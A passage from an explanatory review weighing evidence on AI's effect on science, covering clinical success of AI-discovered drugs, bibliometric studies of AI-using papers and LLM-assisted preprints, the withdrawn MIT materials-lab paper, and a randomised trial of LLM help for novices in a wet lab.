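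Roland calls the group of drugs relatively small but doesn't give its size or the comparison group's success rate. With 40 drugs, the 95% confidence interval around 75% would be 59% to 87%. Most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a known target, so the explanation based on safer targets applies here too.

Success rates across the drug industry have not changed, and drugs are taking longer to develop. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) found that trials lasted longer in 2025 and that the gap between one trial and the next had grown by three months. Some companies may be designing drugs faster, but on average patients are not yet getting them sooner.

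*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, prepared by Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues for a cancer conference in 2026, gives a larger count. Its main figures appear in a consultancy's survey, IntuitionLabs' *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026). Of 117 AI-enabled drugs from 63 companies, 60 (51%) had completed phase I by December 2025, and 8 (7%) had completed phase II. Most of the other drugs were still in trials or waiting for the next one, so these percentages are not success rates. The companies took a median of 6.5 years from their founding to their first phase I trial, far longer than the 12 to 18 months Insilico reports for choosing a candidate. Much of the difference is probably the time it takes to build a company.

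#### Approvals by late 2026

No new drug that AI discovered has FDA approval. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reported this in July, and AIAIAI.FYI still listed none on 18 November. IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA has no category for AI-discovered drugs, so the total depends on how each source defines them. Zasocitinib could become the first in 2027 if computer-aided design counts as AI. Jayatunga and colleagues used a broad definition that includes new uses for old drugs. Under that definition, the first approval arguably came in 2022, when the FDA approved baricitinib for Covid-19.

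A count of zero is not surprising at this stage, because few drugs succeed and most of the 75 compounds entered trials only recently. The FDA's figures imply that about 6% of drugs entering phase I get through all three phases (0.70 × 0.33 × roughly 0.28). At that rate, four or five of the 75 would eventually succeed. Raising phase I success from 70% to 87.5% would increase the overall rate only to about 8% if the later phases stayed the same. Most drugs fail in the later phases, where there is little evidence that AI has helped.

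### Papers that use AI

The largest count for science as a whole comes from *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which *Nature* later accepted. It covers 41.3 million papers in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology from 1980 to 2025.

To find the papers that used AI, the team trained a language model, BERT, on titles and abstracts. The training examples were papers from AI journals and conferences and a random sample of other papers. Experts then labelled 220 papers from each field by hand. Compared with their labels, BERT had an F1-score of 0.875, where

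F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of flagged papers that use AI, and recall is the share of papers using AI that the model flags. If the two are equal, about one in eight flagged papers does not use AI, and the model misses about one in eight of the papers that do.

The BERT model flagged 310,957 papers, or 0.75% of the total. Because AI papers are so rare, small error rates matter. If the model wrongly flagged one in 400 of the other papers, about 100,000 of the flagged papers, or a third, would be false positives. It also could not detect AI use that the authors never mentioned, such as a chatbot that suggested the hypothesis. The study also counts a broad range of methods as AI. Those the model found most often include principal component analysis, a statistical technique from 1901. The study is therefore mainly about data analysis with machine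 learning, and it includes only a preliminary look at language models.

#### Gains for individual scientists

Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Among those who went on to lead research projects, AI users did so after 7.3 years on average, compared with 8.7 for non-users. Teams on AI papers were also smaller, averaging two junior scientists rather than about three.

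The career analysis counted scientists as AI users once they had published one AI paper, which can make AI users look more productive than other scientists. Suppose 0.75% of papers were AI papers, distributed at random among scientists. A scientist with 3 papers would have a 2% chance of having at least one AI paper, and a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance. Prolific scientists would then be more likely to count as AI users even if AI had no effect on their output.

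Hao and colleagues also compared scientists with similar early careers, and the advantage remained. They conclude that AI itself contributes to it, though they acknowledge that they cannot fully establish cause. Their caution seems right, because these scientists may still differ in funding, colleagues or how much data their field has, and any of these could lead to both more AI use and more papers.

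#### Narrower topics

To measure the range of topics, the team used a model that turns each paper into a point in a 768-dimensional space, where papers on similar subjects are close together. They then measured how widely samples of AI papers and samples of other papers spread. The typical spread was 4.63% smaller for AI papers, and it was smaller in all six fields and in more than 70% of the over 200 subfields.

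The abstract describes this as AI shrinking the range of topics that science studies, but the study compared two groups of papers, and one group can be narrower without science as a whole narrowing. AI papers are also under 1% of the total, so they can't have displaced much yet. Some of the similarity may come from the wording, because abstracts that all describe neural networks will resemble one another whatever their subject.

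The study's explanation is still plausible. AI use was almost unrelated to how popular or well funded a topic was, but it was more common where data were plentiful. Researchers who need a large dataset will tend to choose topics that have one and avoid questions with little data, such as how something first arose.

Papers that cited the same earlier paper cited each other 22% less often when the earlier paper used AI. Hao and colleagues call this pattern "lonely crowds", in which many people work around the same popular paper without building on one another's work. However, the papers citing a given AI paper covered slightly more ground (3.46% more) than those citing a non-AI paper, so individual AI papers did not lead to narrower work.

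### Language models and the number of papers

In *Scientific production in the era of large language models* (*Science*, 2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues analysed about two million preprints posted between 2018 and mid-2024. They used software to detect abstracts that a language model had probably helped to write. After authors first showed signs of using one, they posted about a third more papers in physics, mathematics and computing, and over 50% more in biology and the social sciences. The increase was largest for authors with Asian names, many of whom probably write English as a second language.

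The effect on quality is less clear. Among papers with no signs of language model use, those in more complex prose were more likely to be published later in a journal, but among papers with such signs, they were less likely to be. Good prose used to be a rough signal of careful work, but it no longer seems to be. This does not show that the average paper got worse, since authors with sound results and poor English can now also write smoothly.

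Authors may also start using a language model when they have a lot to write up, so some of the increase might have happened anyway. The software detected help with writing, not with ideas, and the data end before capable research agents existed.

Any count of papers also gives each one the same weight. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would add one to the total, and so would Hsu's disputed paper on quantum theory. Researchers could learn more from half as many papers if one of them was important enough. Citations measure attention and are unevenly distributed, with about a fifth of the AI papers in Hao and colleagues' data receiving 80% of them.

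### The withdrawn study of a materials laboratory

The usual way to establish a tool's effect is to decide at random who gets it first. In late 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student in economics at MIT, appeared to have data from such an experiment. His paper, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (2024), described a large, unnamed US company whose laboratory developed materials for healthcare, optics and manufacturing. According to the paper, the company had given 1,018 scientists an AI tool for generating candidate materials, with teams getting access in random order.

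The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials, patent filings rose by 39%, and new product prototypes rose by 17%. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output while the bottom third gained little, because the best were better at judging which of the tool's suggestions to test. Most of the scientists supposedly said they enjoyed their work less.

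People believed this for understandable reasons. Randomly assigned access would have dealt with the problem that affects counts of papers, and following materials through to patents and products would have shown whether the extra candidates were useful. The idea that AI makes expert judgement more valuable also appealed to economists. Daron Acemoglu, who had just won the Nobel Prize in economics, and David Autor, another prominent MIT economist, praised the paper. Newspapers covered it, and Toner-Rodgers submitted it to a leading economics journal. But readers could not inspect the data or ask the company about it.

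In January 2025 a computer scientist with experience in materials science asked Acemoglu and Autor how the tool worked and how the laboratory had benefited from it. They could not resolve the doubts this raised and took the matter to MIT, which reviewed it confidentially. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper to be withdrawn from the journal and the preprint server. It said Toner-Rodgers was no longer at the university but did not publish the outcome of the review, citing student privacy law.

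Outsiders therefore do not know which parts of the account, if any, are true, or whether the experiment took place. Neither the paper's numbers nor its withdrawal is evidence about whether AI helps materials scientists. Even a genuine experiment would have needed independent checks of what the scientists made. The A-Lab's robots seemed to have produced 41 new compounds, but other chemists examined the X-ray data and found reason to doubt it. A 44% rise in "discovered" materials could come from the same kind of mistake.

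There has been at least one sound randomised trial of AI in a laboratory since then. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports that 153 people with little experience attempted standard procedures in a wet lab. Some could use language models and the rest only the internet. About 5% of the first group and 7% of the second completed the core sequence of tasks, a difference that chance easily explains. The group with language models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not significantly. The trial tested beginners following known methods with models from 2025, so it provides little evidence about whether current systems help experienced scientists find anything new.
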